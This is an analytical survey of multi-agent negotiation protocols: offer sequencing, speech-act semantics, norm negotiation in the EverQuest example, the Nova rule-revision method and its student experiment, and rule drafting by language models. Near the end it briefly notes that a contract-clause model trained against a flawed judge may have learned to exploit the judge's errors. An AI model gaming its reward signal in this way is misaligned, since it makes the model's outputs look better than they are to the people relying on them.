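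Keeping rejection separate from counteroffers also lets an agent refuse an offer without revealing what it wants. In Olga and Paul's car sale, Paul rejected two of Olga's offers without making one himself. From each rejection, Olga learned only that he did not want that car at that price, whereas she would have learned what he did want from a counteroffer. This helps an agent that wishes to hide its preferences, but the other agent has to guess them unless the protocol also has moves for asking for and giving reasons.

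| | Four-move protocol | Stacked alternating offers | Request and offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | any | any | two |
| Who can propose after a refusal | the next agent in the order | the agent that refused | the agent that refused, or the other one after a plain rejection |
| When an agent can leave | when it is its turn to propose | on any of its turns | in reply to an offer or a rejection |
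| What forces an end | no repeated proposals, if deals are finite | the deadline | no repeated moves, if outcomes are finite |

### The advantage of moving first

All three protocols need one agent to go first. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how much going first can be worth when two agents take turns proposing how to divide a gain, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the gain by d, a number between 0 and 1.

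Let x be the share that an agent gets when it is the one proposing. If the other agent refuses, it will be the proposer one round later, and will get a share x of a gain that has shrunk to d. Refusing is therefore worth dx to it, and it will accept an offer of dx now but nothing less. The proposer offers exactly this much and keeps the rest, so

x = 1 − dx, which gives x = 1/(1 + d).

Suppose a rule about large jobs would save A and B 19 hours a month between them, and each round of delay reduces the gain by a tenth, so d is 0.9. If A proposes first, it gets 19/1.9 = 10 hours and B gets 9. B cannot do better by refusing, because it would then propose a division of only 17.1 hours and get 17.1/1.9 = 9.

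The first mover's advantage is small here and disappears as d approaches 1. Programs that exchange messages within milliseconds lose almost nothing by waiting another round, so the order of turns should matter little unless each round takes long enough for more jobs to crash. If one agent loses less by waiting than the other, that difference may matter more than who starts.

A deadline can reverse the advantage. Suppose A and B have time for only one offer each. If B rejects A's offer, B can propose to keep all of the remaining 17.1 hours, because A would otherwise get nothing. A must therefore offer B 17.1 hours and keep just 1.9. When the deadline is a time on the clock, agents may not know who will have the last turn, and each has a reason to delay agreement in the hope of getting it. NegMAS has a setting for avoiding ultimatums, but it is off by default.

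Rubinstein's argument also assumes that the agents can divide the gain into shares of any size, but there are only 12 ways to divide the five tasks. The agents could come closer to dividing the gain freely if they added payments to the deal, so that the others paid an agent with three tasks.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein count symmetry among the aims of a good protocol, partly because agents then don't have to decide who will play which role. Drawing lots for the first turn would give the agents equal chances, but one of them would still have the advantage. The protocol is more symmetric if every agent makes an offer before anyone replies, although one offer is still put to the others first. When the same agents negotiate many rules, rotating the first turn may be enough.

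### What accepting commits an agent to

In the four-move protocol, the final acceptance has a public effect. Boella and van der Torre add the deal's obligations and sanctions to the rules of the system. The speech acts that FIPA (2002) adopted as a standard work differently, because their definitions refer to what the sender believes and intends. Agent i accepts a proposal from agent j as follows:

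⟨i, accept-proposal(j, ⟨j, act⟩, φ)⟩ ≡ ⟨i, inform(j, Iᵢ Done(⟨j, act⟩, φ))⟩

The right side means that i informs j that i intends j to perform the action once the condition φ is true. Before sending the message, i must believe that it has this intention, and must not believe that j already has a view on whether it does. The expected effect is that j comes to believe that i has the intention.

An agent that accepts in this sense only reports its own state of mind about what the other agent should do. If the accepting agent is to perform the action itself, the right speech act is "agree", which differs only in who acts. A rule that applies equally to A and B would need both speech acts. Both also refer to an action that somebody performs, so they are a rather awkward fit for a rule against starting a large job.

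An acceptance under FIPA can also carry conditions. In the standard's example, an agent accepts an offer to meet at any time on Tuesday and adds that the meeting will be at 11.00. B's reply, "fine, but not at night", could therefore count as a conditional acceptance under FIPA. Under the four-move protocol, B would have to reject A's deal and propose another when its turn came. This is slower, but it leaves no doubt about which rule both agents have accepted.

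Suppose A accepts the even-handed rule on Monday, and on Tuesday starts a large job while B has one running. Under FIPA's definition, A misused "accept" only if it lacked the intention on Monday. Tuesday's job does not prove this, since A may have dropped the intention overnight. An outsider can check neither A's intention nor the belief behind KQML's "tell". Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objects that there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of agents with different designs.

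If an acceptance creates a public commitment instead, an outsider can establish that A broke the rule from just the messages in which A accepted it and the machine's log of the violation, without knowing A's intentions. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2013) gives the example of banks settling a trade. A protocol that specifies only the flow of messages leaves each bank to decide what "settled" means. To make compliance checkable, the protocol must also specify that settling discharges the commitments that arose from the trade.

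As a compromise, Boella and colleagues keep the vocabulary of goals and beliefs but apply it to the attitudes an agent has publicly expressed. An agent that announces a goal is publicly committed to it and cannot later announce the opposite, whatever it privately wants.

With public commitments, an agent that accepts a rule without meaning to follow it looks exactly like an honest one until its first breach. The other parties can then establish what happened and apply the sanction. Private definitions could still be useful to an owner who controls every agent and can inspect their programs.

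### Proposing a rule through Agent2Agent

Agents built by different companies now often need a common way to exchange messages. One current standard is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and donated to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the company's *A year of open collaboration* (2026).

A2A has no speech act for proposing, accepting or rejecting a rule. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference for version 1, lists eleven operations for sending messages; following, listing and cancelling tasks; managing notifications about tasks; and fetching a description of an agent. The state "rejected" applies to a task that an agent has decided not to perform. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes negotiation among its goals, but this is negotiation over the form of the exchange, such as text, files or structured data.

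An A2A message has fields for its content, the sender's role and the task it belongs to. It has no standard field for the speech act, whereas every KQML message had one. Agents can still propose a rule in ordinary text, but this introduces ambiguity.

They could also treat each proposal as a task, which the receiver completes by accepting. This would be clumsy, because a rejected task can't receive further messages and a counterproposal would have to start a new task. Each A2A message also goes to only one agent, so in a group of three the proposer would have to contact the other two separately and forward each one's answer to the other.

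Developers could add the four moves to A2A through an extension. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent can offer methods beyond the core protocol and declare them in its agent card, the file that describes it to others. Messages could carry the rule itself as structured data, and an agent could mark the extension as required, but the extension would work only between agents that support it. In 1998, *Agent Communication Languages* described a similar tension between a shared standard and the dialects that particular groups need.

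Such an extension would have to define acceptance as a public commitment. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A assumes that an agent cannot see another's memory, model or internal plan. With a definition like FIPA's, an agent therefore could not check whether another's acceptance was genuine.

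## From individual goals to an accepted norm

The four-move protocol determines who may speak and when, but it leaves open what is worth proposing. Boella and colleagues fill this gap with the social delegation cycle, which starts from what the individual agents want and ends with a norm that all of them have accepted. It has four steps:

1. The agents announce what they want and what they can do.
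2. They negotiate a shared goal.
3. They negotiate obligations that would achieve the shared goal, and sanctions for agents that fail to do their part.
4. Each agent publicly accepts the norm by naming one of its own goals that the norm serves.

The agents use the four-move protocol for both negotiations. Roughly, they settle the norm's benefits in step 2 and its burdens in step 3.

The example comes from the online game EverQuest. Its publisher, Sony, had intended a monster called the Sleeper to be unkillable, but nearly 200 players from three guilds put aside their differences and killed it after a battle of about three hours. Boella and colleagues imagine three negotiators, a, b and c, planning such an attack. Each represents a group of players with the same abilities.

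### Announcing goals and powers

An agent announces a goal with the speech act "desire". When b sends

desire(b, "hit its feet")

it becomes publicly committed to that goal, and c can adopt the same goal by answering "Me too!". To save messages, an agent can also attribute a goal to everyone. If a sends

desireall(a, "scare it to death")

then any agent that doesn't share the goal has to answer "Not me!", as c does. Agents can give each goal one of five priorities, from "essential" down to "possible". The speech acts "power" and "powerall" work in the same way for what agents can do. After this step, the negotiators have the following table:

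| | Attack | Who wants it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | hit its feet | b, c | a |
| g2 | hit it with stones | b, c | a, b |
| g3 | shoot it in the eyes | c | a, b, c |
| g4 | show it a picture of M. | a | b, c |
| g5 | scare it to death | a, b | c |

Treating silence as consent is convenient when there are hundreds of players, but it is riskier for powers than for goals. If a player misses a "desireall" message, the others assume it has a goal it doesn't have, whereas if it misses a "powerall" message, they may rely on it for an attack it cannot make.

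### Agreeing on a shared goal

At this stage a deal is a set of goals, and it must meet two conditions:

- The agents together have the power to achieve every goal in the set.
- For each agent, the set contains at least one goal that the agent wants and that no existing norm already requires anyone to achieve.

Boella and colleagues simplify the table before applying these conditions. They drop b's wish for stones and c's wish for shooting, so that each agent wants only attacks it cannot make itself. They also assume that a norm already requires agent a to hit the Sleeper's feet, so g1 no longer counts as a benefit for anyone. The deal must therefore include g5 for b and g2 for c. Agent a also wants g5, so it needs nothing further.

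Boella and colleagues conclude that two deals are possible, {g2, g5} and {g2, g4, g5}. But the conditions as written admit any set that contains both g2 and g5, because they require something for every agent but don't exclude goals that nobody needs. For example, {g2, g3, g5} is admissible, since a can throw stones, b can shoot and c can scare the Sleeper. Each of g1, g3 and g4 can be included or left out, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 admissible deals.

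The list of two would be correct if each goal in the set also had to be one that somebody wants and no existing norm covers. Boella and colleagues probably intended this condition, because they say they restrict the deals to new goals. It would exclude g1, which the existing norm covers, and g3, which nobody wants after the simplification.

The simplification also affects the result. If b and c keep all the goals they announced, there are eight admissible deals even with the further condition. They include {g2, g4}, in which nobody scares the Sleeper to death, and {g3, g5}, in which c gets only the attack it gave the lowest priority. The conditions don't take priorities into account, so a deal can meet them by giving an agent something it hardly cares about.

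In the negotiation, agent a proposes {g2, g5}. Agent b rejects this and proposes {g2, g4, g5}. Boella and colleagues expect everyone to accept b's proposal as the last one possible. But there are eight admissible deals, so six would remain untried even if no deal could be proposed twice. The actual rule only stops agents from repeating their own proposals, so the three agents could make up to 24 proposals in total.

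It is also unclear why b makes this proposal. Agent b gets g5 under either deal, and only a wants the picture that b's version adds. Perhaps b is considering how the tasks would be divided. Under {g2, g5}, c has to scare the Sleeper and either a or b has to throw the stones, so b might have to work while a does nothing.

### Merging desires

In their earlier version of the cycle, Boella and van der Torre instead require the shared goal to come from merging the agents' sets of desires into one consistent set. A merging method is acceptable if it meets nine conditions. For example, the result must respect any fixed constraints, keep every desire if all the desires are compatible, and not depend on how the agents word them.

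Another of the nine is a fairness condition. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, explain it as a ban on giving preference to one of two parties. Let K₁ and K₂ be the wishes of two agents, each compatible with the constraints in full, and let M be the merger of the two. Then

M ∧ K₁ is consistent if and only if M ∧ K₂ is consistent.

Suppose agents A and B share a machine and each wants it to itself at night. The merger "A gets the nights" agrees with A's wish and contradicts B's, so the fairness condition rules it out as favouritism. "One of them gets the nights" passes because it is compatible with either wish. "Nobody uses the machine at night" also passes, because it contradicts both, so the condition doesn't guarantee that either agent gets what it wants.

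Nor does it prevent a majority from overruling a minority. Konieczny and Pino Pérez give the example of four people who own a block of flats and are considering a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more of these would raise the rent. Owners 1 and 2 want all three and do not mind the rent. Owner 3 wants nothing built and no increase, and owner 4 wants the court and the car park without an increase. A plan can differ from an owner's wishes on up to four points, namely the three buildings and the rent:

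| Plan | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build all three, rent rises | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Build only the tennis court | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Build nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Minimising the total disagreement results in building all three, although owner 3 then gets nothing. Minimising the largest disagreement first results in building only the tennis court or only the car park, which score equally. Both methods meet the fairness condition. Boella and van der Torre allow agents to propose a shared goal from any acceptable merger, including one that favours a majority, so an agent in owner 3's position would have to rely on its veto.

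The fairness condition compares two agents at a time, so it cannot settle a conflict that arises only among several. Boella and van der Torre describe four agents with the desires p, q, "if p, then r" and "if q, then not r". For example, p could be running backups at night, q installing updates at night, and r switching off the network. Any two of these desires are compatible, but all four together would require the network to be both off and on. The group could drop either the fourth agent's desire or the first agent's, and both results would count as fair.

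The later version seems better on this point because every agent has to get at least one goal. It is also easier to use. Boella and van der Torre acknowledge that checking whether a shared goal meets the conditions on mergers is not trivial, and few players would want to write their wishes as logical formulas. In the later version, players type their goals in ordinary language and select them from a table.

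### Dividing the tasks

Once the agents have agreed on a shared goal S, they have to divide it. Each deal now consists of two functions. The function o₁ gives each agent the goals it must achieve, and o₂ gives each agent the goals it will lose if it fails. Boella and colleagues set these conditions:

- Each agent has the power to do what the deal requires of it.
- No group of agents has the power to achieve the goals that serve as sanctions.
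- The obligations together make up the shared goal, so that o₁(a) ∪ o₁(b) ∪ o₁(c) = S.
- If the group could fulfil all its obligations before the deal, it still can afterwards.

For S = {g2, g4, g5}, only c can scare the Sleeper, while a or b can throw the stones and b or c can show the picture. If each task goes to one agent, there are four possible divisions, and only one of them gives every agent a single task. The agents adopt that division as norm n, and each then names a goal that the norm serves:

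accept-norm(a, n, g4)

accept-norm(b, n, g5)

accept-norm(c, n, g2)

| Goal | Who can do it | Who must do it | Who accepts the norm for its sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| g2, stones | a, b | a | c |
| g4, picture | b, c | b | a |
| g5, scaring | c | c | b |

The agents have in effect formed a circle in which a works for c, c for b, and b for a. The work is not divided evenly, though, because the existing norm also requires a to hit the Sleeper's feet.

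The last condition also has a gap when norms already exist. It should concern what each agent can do, but it concerns only what the group can achieve. Suppose each negotiator's players had time for only one attack, and a deal for {g2, g5} required a to throw the stones. The deal would meet the condition, because the group could still carry out g1, g2 and g5 if b threw the stones instead, even though a cannot both throw stones and hit the Sleeper's feet.

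The example doesn't include sanctions. Boella and colleagues say these can be added in the obvious way, but none of the five goals can serve as one, because each is within some agent's power to achieve. For instance, c cannot threaten to stop scaring the Sleeper if a throws no stones. The sanction has to be the loss of something outside the agents' control, such as a prize that only the game's software can award. Boella and colleagues suggest removing an offender from the coalition or lowering its reputation, but these would fit the definition only if the agents could not control either.

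### Reasons to accept a norm

After accepting the deal, the negotiators must also accept the norm. One reason for this extra step is that negotiators often act for others. The players whom a, b and c represent still have to decide whether to join the attack.

Boella and van der Torre take the basic condition for acceptance from Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum. An autonomous agent accepts a norm only if it sees doing so as a way to achieve some further goal of its own. That goal may be to earn praise, to avoid punishment, or to bring about a natural result of the norm. The agent need not want what the norm requires of it if it benefits when everyone keeps the norm, as a does when b shows the Sleeper the picture. Conte and colleagues add that an agent will not recognise a rule as a norm if it believes the rule serves only its issuer's private interest. A's first proposal on the shared machine,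 which restricted only B, would probably have failed for this reason.

In the EverQuest example, each negotiator can always name a goal, because the shared goal already had to contain something new for each of them and the obligations cover all of it. The remaining risk is that the others do not keep the norm.

Boella and van der Torre therefore use two tests. Agent a accepts a norm if

1. some desire of a's is unfulfilled without the norm and fulfilled with it, and
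2. each of the other agents would do best to keep the norm, assuming that everyone else keeps it.

Boella and van der Torre describe acceptance as weighing benefits against costs, but an agent passes the first test if it gains anything, whatever it loses. The second test leaves out agent a itself, so a could accept a norm that it has good reason to break. If all the agents apply the tests, though, agents b and c will notice this and reject the norm.

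The second test is a version of quasi-stability, which Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, defines for two agents. A law restricts agent 1 to a set of strategies S′ and agent 2 to a set T′. The agents are cautious, and judge each strategy by the worst result it could bring while the other agent obeys the law. For agent 1, this is

U₁(s, T′) = the lowest value of U₁(s, t) for any t in T′.

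The law is quasi-stable if neither agent can guarantee itself a higher payoff with a forbidden strategy than with the best permitted one. It must also be useful, meaning that it lets each agent guarantee itself some minimum payoff.

Without a sanction, the EverQuest norm fails this test. Suppose agent a gains 5 from each of the two attacks it wants and loses 1 by throwing stones. If b and c follow the norm, a gets 10 − 1 = 9 by throwing stones and 10 by doing nothing. Agents b and c also do better by doing nothing, because none of the three wants its own task done. The norm would be quasi-stable if an agent that broke it were certain to be sanctioned and lost more from the sanction than from doing its task.

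Large groups may need sanctions even when their members want the task done. Boella and van der Torre consider tasks that succeed if most of the agents contribute. If 180 players are supposed to attack by throwing stones and 150 are enough, one player can stay away to save effort and the attack will still succeed.

Tennenholtz also proves that a rule can be more stable if it leaves the agents some choice. Suppose two agents each choose one of four investments, A to D. Both earn 1 if they keep to A and B. C earns 5 against B but loses 1 against A, and D earns 5 against A but loses 1 against B. If a rule assigns each agent either A or B, either agent can gain by switching to D if the other is assigned A, or to C if the other is assigned B. But a rule that forbids only C and D is quasi-stable, because an agent that breaks it might lose 1, whereas one that keeps it is sure of earning 1.

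This result depends on the agents' caution. An agent that expects the other to choose A and B equally often would expect to earn (5 − 1)/2 = 2 on average from C, so it would break the rule. Quasi-stability also covers only an agent that breaks a rule alone. It does not stop two agents from breaking the rule together, or give an agent a reason to keep following it once others have stopped.

### Unequal power

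Boella and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals, and count an agent as more powerful if it can achieve more of them. By this measure a, b and c are equal, since each can make three of the attacks. But c has an advantage, because no deal can succeed without it. Agents b and c could satisfy each other without a if b threw the stones and c scared the Sleeper. Agents a and c could manage without b in the same way. Without c, b could get nothing new that it wants.

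Boella and van der Torre note that being the only agent able to do something can help or hurt that agent. As the only one able to scare the Sleeper, c is certain to get that task. But the others need c's agreement, so it can refuse the additional task of showing the picture. In the four-move protocol, a and b also have vetoes, which limits this advantage. A protocol that allowed some of the agents to agree without the rest would give c much more power, because c could choose its partner.

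Earlier norms also affect who has power. If a did not already have to hit the Sleeper's feet, {g1, g4} would satisfy all three agents, and a and b could carry it out without c. Because the existing norm already requires a to do the one thing that only a can do, c is indispensable.

An agent may also gain by hiding a power. If agent a had answered "Not me!" when the others discussed throwing stones, the task would have gone to b, and a would have achieved both of its goals without any new duty. The protocol does not check what agents say about their powers. Zlotkin and Rosenschein tried to remove this same incentive to lie through their choice of protocol.

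Unequal power makes a designer's task easier in one respect. Tennenholtz studied stable laws, which are quasi-stable laws under which all the permitted strategies give an agent the same payoff. Some games have no stable law, and finding one is NP-complete in general. The problem becomes tractable if one agent has far fewer strategies than the other. If the weaker agent has ten strategies and the stronger has a thousand, there are only about a thousand (2^10) ways to restrict the weaker agent, and a program can check them all.

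Language-model agents may not use the power they have. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good an alternative each side had and how much time pressure it faced in price negotiations. The models ignored their leverage when making opening offers, and conceded more from a stronger position than from a weaker one. In a bargaining game about supply chains, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models created more value, but how they divided it varied markedly depending on which companies' models were bargaining. Both studies concern trade, and newer models have since replaced those tested in the first. Still, they suggest that an agent in c's position might give its advantage away, or that the division of tasks might depend on who built the negotiators.

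### Untested assumptions

Boella and colleagues worked through the EverQuest example by hand, without testing the protocol on software agents or players. The players who killed the Sleeper organised themselves without the protocol. There is therefore no evidence yet that negotiating a shared goal first leads to faster agreement or better norms than proposing rules directly.

The example also leaves out the purpose of the attack. The five goals are ways of attacking the Sleeper, but the model does not connect any combination of them with killing it. The agents could fulfil every obligation, achieve the shared goal and still lose the battle. To prevent this, they would have to break the aim of killing the Sleeper down into tasks, which Boella and colleagues leave for further research.

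It is also unclear what should happen if the agents agree on a norm that then fails the test for acceptance. Boella and van der Torre suggest that agents could repeat the steps, or that stricter conditions on proposals could ensure that every negotiated norm is acceptable, but they develop neither idea. They expect agents to look ahead by working backwards from the possible ends of the negotiation, which requires a limit on its length and knowledge of what the other agents want. Publicly announced goals provide some of that knowledge if the agents are honest about them.

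## Making a counterproposal by revising a rule

An agent that dislikes a proposed rule may object to only one part of it. In Nova, the negotiation method of Aydoğan and colleagues, an agent therefore answers an offer by revising the rule it has just received. In their sample negotiation, a government agency and a hospital bargain over access to patients' records, using directed norms and the stacked alternating offers protocol:

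| Turn | Proposer | Rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agency | a(agency, hospital, true, read) | |
| 2 | hospital | p(agency, hospital, true, read) | type |
| 3 | agency | a(agency, hospital, case, read) | type and condition |
| 4 | hospital | a(officer, hospital, case, read) | who may read |

The agency asks for access to every record, and the hospital replies with a total ban. The agency then limits its request to situations where someone has presented a case. Finally, the hospital narrows the right from the whole agency to an officer. The last rule contains the terms "officer" and "case", which were in neither side's first offer.

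### Three revisions and their scores

An actor revision changes whom the rule binds or who the other party is. A proposition revision changes the condition or the act. A type revision turns one type of directed norm into another, such as an authorization into a prohibition.

An agent decides which revisions are improvements by consulting its private ontology, which lists the acts that help or harm each of its values. The hospital's ontology might list reading records as harming privacy and helping national security. When a rule harms a value, the agent can improve it by applying it to a narrower role, weakening it, or changing its type so that it helps the value. When a rule helps a value, the agent can apply it to a wider role or strengthen it. The agent can also replace a condition with one it prefers.

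Most revisions help one value and harm another, so each agent gives its values weights that add up to 1. The score of a revision is the total weight of the values it helps, minus the total weight of the values it harms. Suppose the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and security a weight of 0.3. Narrowing the right from the agency to an officer helps privacy and harms security, so it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the hospital. If the agency has these weights reversed, the same revision scores −0.4 for the agency. An agent considers only revisions that score above zero.

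### A norm-value graph for the hospital

When the first offer arrives, the agent works out which rules it could reach from there by a series of improvements. The result is a norm-value graph, in which each point is a rule and each arrow is a revision with its score. A rule's score is the sum of the scores along the best path to it.

Suppose each rule can concern the agency or an officer, apply always or only when there is a case, and be an authorization or a prohibition. This makes eight rules. If the agency opens by asking for access to every record, the hospital's graph gives them the following scores:

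| Rule | Steps on the longest path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agency may read any record | 0 | 0 |
| An officer may read any record | 1 | 0.4 |
| The agency may read a record when there is a case | 1 | 0.4 |
| An officer may read a record when there is a case | 2 | 0.8 |
| An officer must not read a record when there is a case | 3 | 1.2 |
| The agency must not read a record when there is a case | 4 | 1.6 |
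| An officer must never read a record | 4 | 1.6 |
| The agency must never read a record | 5 | 2.0 |

The total ban scores 2.0 because the hospital can reach it from the agency's offer in five steps that score 0.4 each. The hospital narrows the right to an officer, requires a case, turns the right into a prohibition, widens the prohibition to the whole agency and drops the condition. It could also reach the ban in one revision, but by that route the ban would score 0.4.

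In this graph, each score is only a count of steps. Every revision helps privacy and harms security, so an agent that barely prefers privacy, with weights of 0.51 for privacy and 0.49 for security, would rank the rules exactly as the hospital does. The scores also do not reflect how much a revision matters, so narrowing access from a thousand officials to one would count the same as narrowing it from two to one.

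The weights matter more when a revision affects only one value. For example, the hospital's ontology might list a warrant as better for privacy than a case but have no entry for the effect on security. Nova treats a missing entry as no effect, so replacing "case" with "warrant" would score 0.7, although the entry may be missing only because whoever built the ontology knew little about security.

### Accept or counter

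Before replying to an offer, the agent works out which rule it would propose next. It accepts the offer if it scores at least as well as that rule, and otherwise proposes the rule. Whether it accepts therefore depends on how quickly it lowers its demands.

Aydoğan and colleagues control this with a target depth, which is the number of steps between the other side's first offer and the rule the agent will propose. They describe an agent that begins at the greatest depth and comes down as the deadline approaches. However, the formula they print is

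target depth = maximum depth × current time / deadline,

which starts at zero and rises. Under this formula, the hospital's first target would be the agency's own opening offer. Since that offer scores as well as itself, the hospital would accept it at once. The students in the experiment described below needed more than eight rounds on average, so the software presumably did something else. The simplest formula that fits the description is

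target depth = maximum depth × (1 − current time / deadline).

With a deadline of five minutes and a maximum depth of five, the hospital comes down one step a minute. Suppose the agency makes one concession and then repeats itself:

| Minute | Agency's offer | Score | Hospital's next proposal | Score | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | agency may read any record | 0 | agency must never read | 2.0 | counter |
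| 1 | agency may read when there is a case | 0.4 | agency must not read when there is a case | 1.6 | counter |
| 2 | the same | 0.4 | officer must not read when there is a case | 1.2 | counter |
| 3 | the same | 0.4 | officer may read when there is a case | 0.8 | counter |
| 4 | the same | 0.4 | agency may read when there is a case | 0.4 | accept |

At minute 1, two prohibitions have the same depth and score. Nova breaks such ties by choosing the rule most similar to the other side's latest offer, which here is the prohibition with the same subject and condition as that offer.

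The proposals at minutes 1 and 2 are odd because they forbid reading when there is a case but do not mention reading without one. They are useful steps towards the total ban, but no hospital would want either as its final rule. A designer could keep such rules in the graph but exclude them from the offers.

The agency could have had a deal at minute 3, but got a better one by waiting another minute. If it had repeated its opening offer for the full five minutes, it would have got everything it asked for. An agent that always concedes until it reaches the other side's first offer therefore rewards opponents for making an extreme demand and waiting.

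A minimum would prevent this. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, use a formula that includes one. If u₀ is the agent's opening target, m its minimum, t the time and T the deadline, the target is

u(t) = m + (u₀ − m)(1 − (t/T)^(1/β)).

The number β controls how quickly the target falls. With β = 1 it falls steadily. When half the time has passed, the target has fallen a quarter of the way to the minimum with β = 0.5, and 71% of the way with β = 2. If the hospital set its minimum at 0.8, which is the score of access for an officer with a case, its target at minute 4 would be 0.8 + 1.2 × 0.2 = 1.04 with β = 1. It would refuse the agency's offer of 0.4 and risk reaching no agreement.

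This formula also lowers the score rather than the depth. When revisions have different scores, a rule with fewer steps can have a higher total. Three steps of 0.4 make 1.2, whereas two steps of 0.7 make 1.4, so a Nova agent that moves from the first rule to the second goes down one step in depth but demands more.

### An experiment with students

Aydoğan and colleagues had 16 computer science students negotiate on behalf of the government agency. Nova played the hospital in one negotiation, and a simpler program, the baseline, played it in another. The baseline began at the maximum depth and came down one step with each offer, regardless of the time remaining. Each negotiation had a five-minute deadline, and students built their offers from drop-down menus.

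Seven students had a challenging task, which was to obtain access without any restrictions. The other nine had a concession task, in which access for one officer with a national security case was enough. Asterisks mark the differences that were significant at the 5% level:

| Measure | Challenging: Nova | Challenging: baseline | Concession: Nova | Concession: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
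| Number of rounds | 8.71 | 11 | 8.56 | 9.78 |
| Rating of the agreement (0 to 10) | 6.43 | 3.71 | 7.78* | 4.56 |
| Collaboration (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 3.21 | 4.78* | 3.33 |
| Transparency (1 to 7) | 4.86 | 4.71 | 4.78* | 4.00 |

Social welfare is the average of the two sides' scores for the outcome. The differences in welfare were large relative to the spread of the results, but with so few students they could have arisen by chance (p = 0.08 and p = 0.09). The differences in the number of rounds were even less certain (p = 0.27 and p = 0.37). In the challenging setting, one student rated Nova 1 and the baseline 10 despite reaching similar agreements with both, and Aydoğan and colleagues think this student is the main reason the ratings did not differ significantly.

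The welfare figures probably reflect how often the students reached a deal at all. Three students in each setting reached no deal with the baseline. If a failure counts as zero, the baseline's successful negotiations averaged 0.28 × 7/4 = 0.49 in the challenging setting and 0.33 × 9/6 = 0.50 in the concession setting, about the same as Nova's average. This is expected if privacy and security conflict directly, because one side then gains whatever the other loses and every deal averages about 0.5, whoever it favours.

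The baseline may have failed because it took too long to offer access. The students' instructions list three subjects, two types of rule, three acts, three kinds of data and six conditions, which make 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 324 possible rules. If the hospital ranked all the options in the opposite order to the students, its longest path would have 11 steps among the authorizations, one step to a prohibition and 11 more among the prohibitions. The baseline would start from step 23, so its first 12 proposals would all be prohibitions. Most students would have finished or run out of time by then, whereas Nova would begin to offer access about halfway through the five minutes.

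The negotiation records fit this account. Students negotiating with the baseline often spent 10 to 15 rounds with one side proposing an authorization and the other a prohibition, and ended with a prohibition or no deal. Most negotiations with Nova ended in an authorization, usually the first one it offered. One student kept negotiating for five more rounds after that offer and got a rule with more precise terms.

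The experiment mainly compares two timetables for conceding. Both programs chose their offers by depth in a norm-value graph, so the results can't show whether revising rules this way works better than generating them another way. The study does show that people can bargain over formal rules with a program and reach agreement within minutes. It also gives some reason to pace concessions by the clock when negotiating with a person who has limited time.

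The evidence for the students' preference is weaker than the reported significance levels imply. Three of the ten comparisons were significant, but none would remain so after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Under the printed instructions, every student also faced Nova first and the baseline second, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. Aydoğan and colleagues propose a larger experiment, with more baselines and with negotiations between people.

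### More rules, more parties and sanctions

The experiment involved two parties and one rule at a time. Nova's definitions allow an offer to contain several rules, but the graph could then become very large. With the students' menus, two rules would allow 324 × 324 = 104,976 combinations. Aydoğan and colleagues acknowledge that building the whole graph may take a long time, especially when the other side opens with the agent's least preferred offer.

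Nova steers its proposals towards the latest offer, which works with a single opponent but would create a problem with a third party involved. If a patients' group joined the talks, the hospital might move towards the agency's last offer and away from a rule that the patients had nearly accepted.

Offers in Nova also leave out sanctions. The hospital might accept access for the whole agency if any official who leaked a record lost access for a year, but it cannot propose this. Aydoğan and colleagues suggest adding sanctions. Agents could then revise the sanction as another part of the rule, but the ontology would need entries for how each penalty affects each value.

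Somebody has to write all these entries by hand, which is harder when an act has mixed effects. If reading a record harms privacy but notifying the patient helps it, Nova may be unable to classify a rule that allows both together, and then needs an explicit preference between the combined act and an alternative. The entries can also go out of date. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) describe an open challenge of keeping rules and values aligned as members join, leave and change their minds.

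### Revisions by language models

Language models can supply some of this material. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides a workplace rule into five parts: its scope, its trigger, what it requires, the evidence of a breach and the procedure for dealing with one. Templates and the workplace's records provide about 34 candidate parts for each task, and a language model adds about 17 more. A search program then changes the parts of the rule over 200 steps. Unlike Nova, it sometimes accepts a change that makes the rule slightly worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a rule that no single change would improve.

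This method raised the average quality of the rules from 68.8% to 81.0%, as scored by another language model. Requiring evidence would also help in bargaining, because it stops an agent from proposing a rule that depends on records nobody keeps. But the program has only one drafter and no opponent, so it searches for a good rule without needing anyone else to accept it.

*Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves similar clauses from past contracts, which a language model then uses to rewrite a disputed clause. Given five examples, the untrained model produced an acceptable clause 67.5% of the time, and training raised this to 81.9%. However, the program that judged the clauses also provided the reward during training, and it misjudged about 15% of real revisions, so the model may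 partly have learned to exploit the program's mistakes.

A mediator can also draft the compromise. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025), a language model writes ten sentences that combine the positions of two groups. A program then maps the sentences to points in a space where similar meanings are close together, and picks the one closest to the average of the two positions, giving the larger group more weight. Simulated agents with views on global warming reached a majority after 4.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.5 when the model wrote only one sentence and 41.8 when it wrote a random one. The agents generally preferred whichever sentence was closer to their own. Closeness could be a poor guide for rules, because "may read" and "may not read" are worded almost identically but have opposite meanings.

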